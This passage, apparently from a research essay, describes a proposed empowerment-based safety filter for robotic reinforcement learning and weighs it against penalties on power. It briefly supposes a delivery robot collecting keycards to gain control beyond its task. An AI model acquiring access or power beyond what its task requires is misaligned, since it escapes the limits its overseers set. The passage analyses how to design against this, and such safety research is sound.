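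Anže Rifel's *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proposes using empowerment for safety, but it would penalise a robot for entering states with low empowerment rather than high. A robot in a low-empowerment state may be unable to recover. Rifel plans to test the idea first on a pendulum and then on a robot that moves objects around a workspace with no-go zones. Rifel expects fewer safety violations, with slower learning if the penalty is strong, but reports no results yet.

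This filter and a penalty on power would push an agent in opposite directions. If the filter rewarded every additional bit of empowerment, it would give the delivery robot a reason to collect keycards. If it applied only below a fixed minimum, such as the empowerment the robot needs to back away from a collision, it would give the robot no reason to gain control beyond that level. A developer could combine such a minimum with a penalty on empowerment above what the task requires, but would have to estimate both limits for every task.
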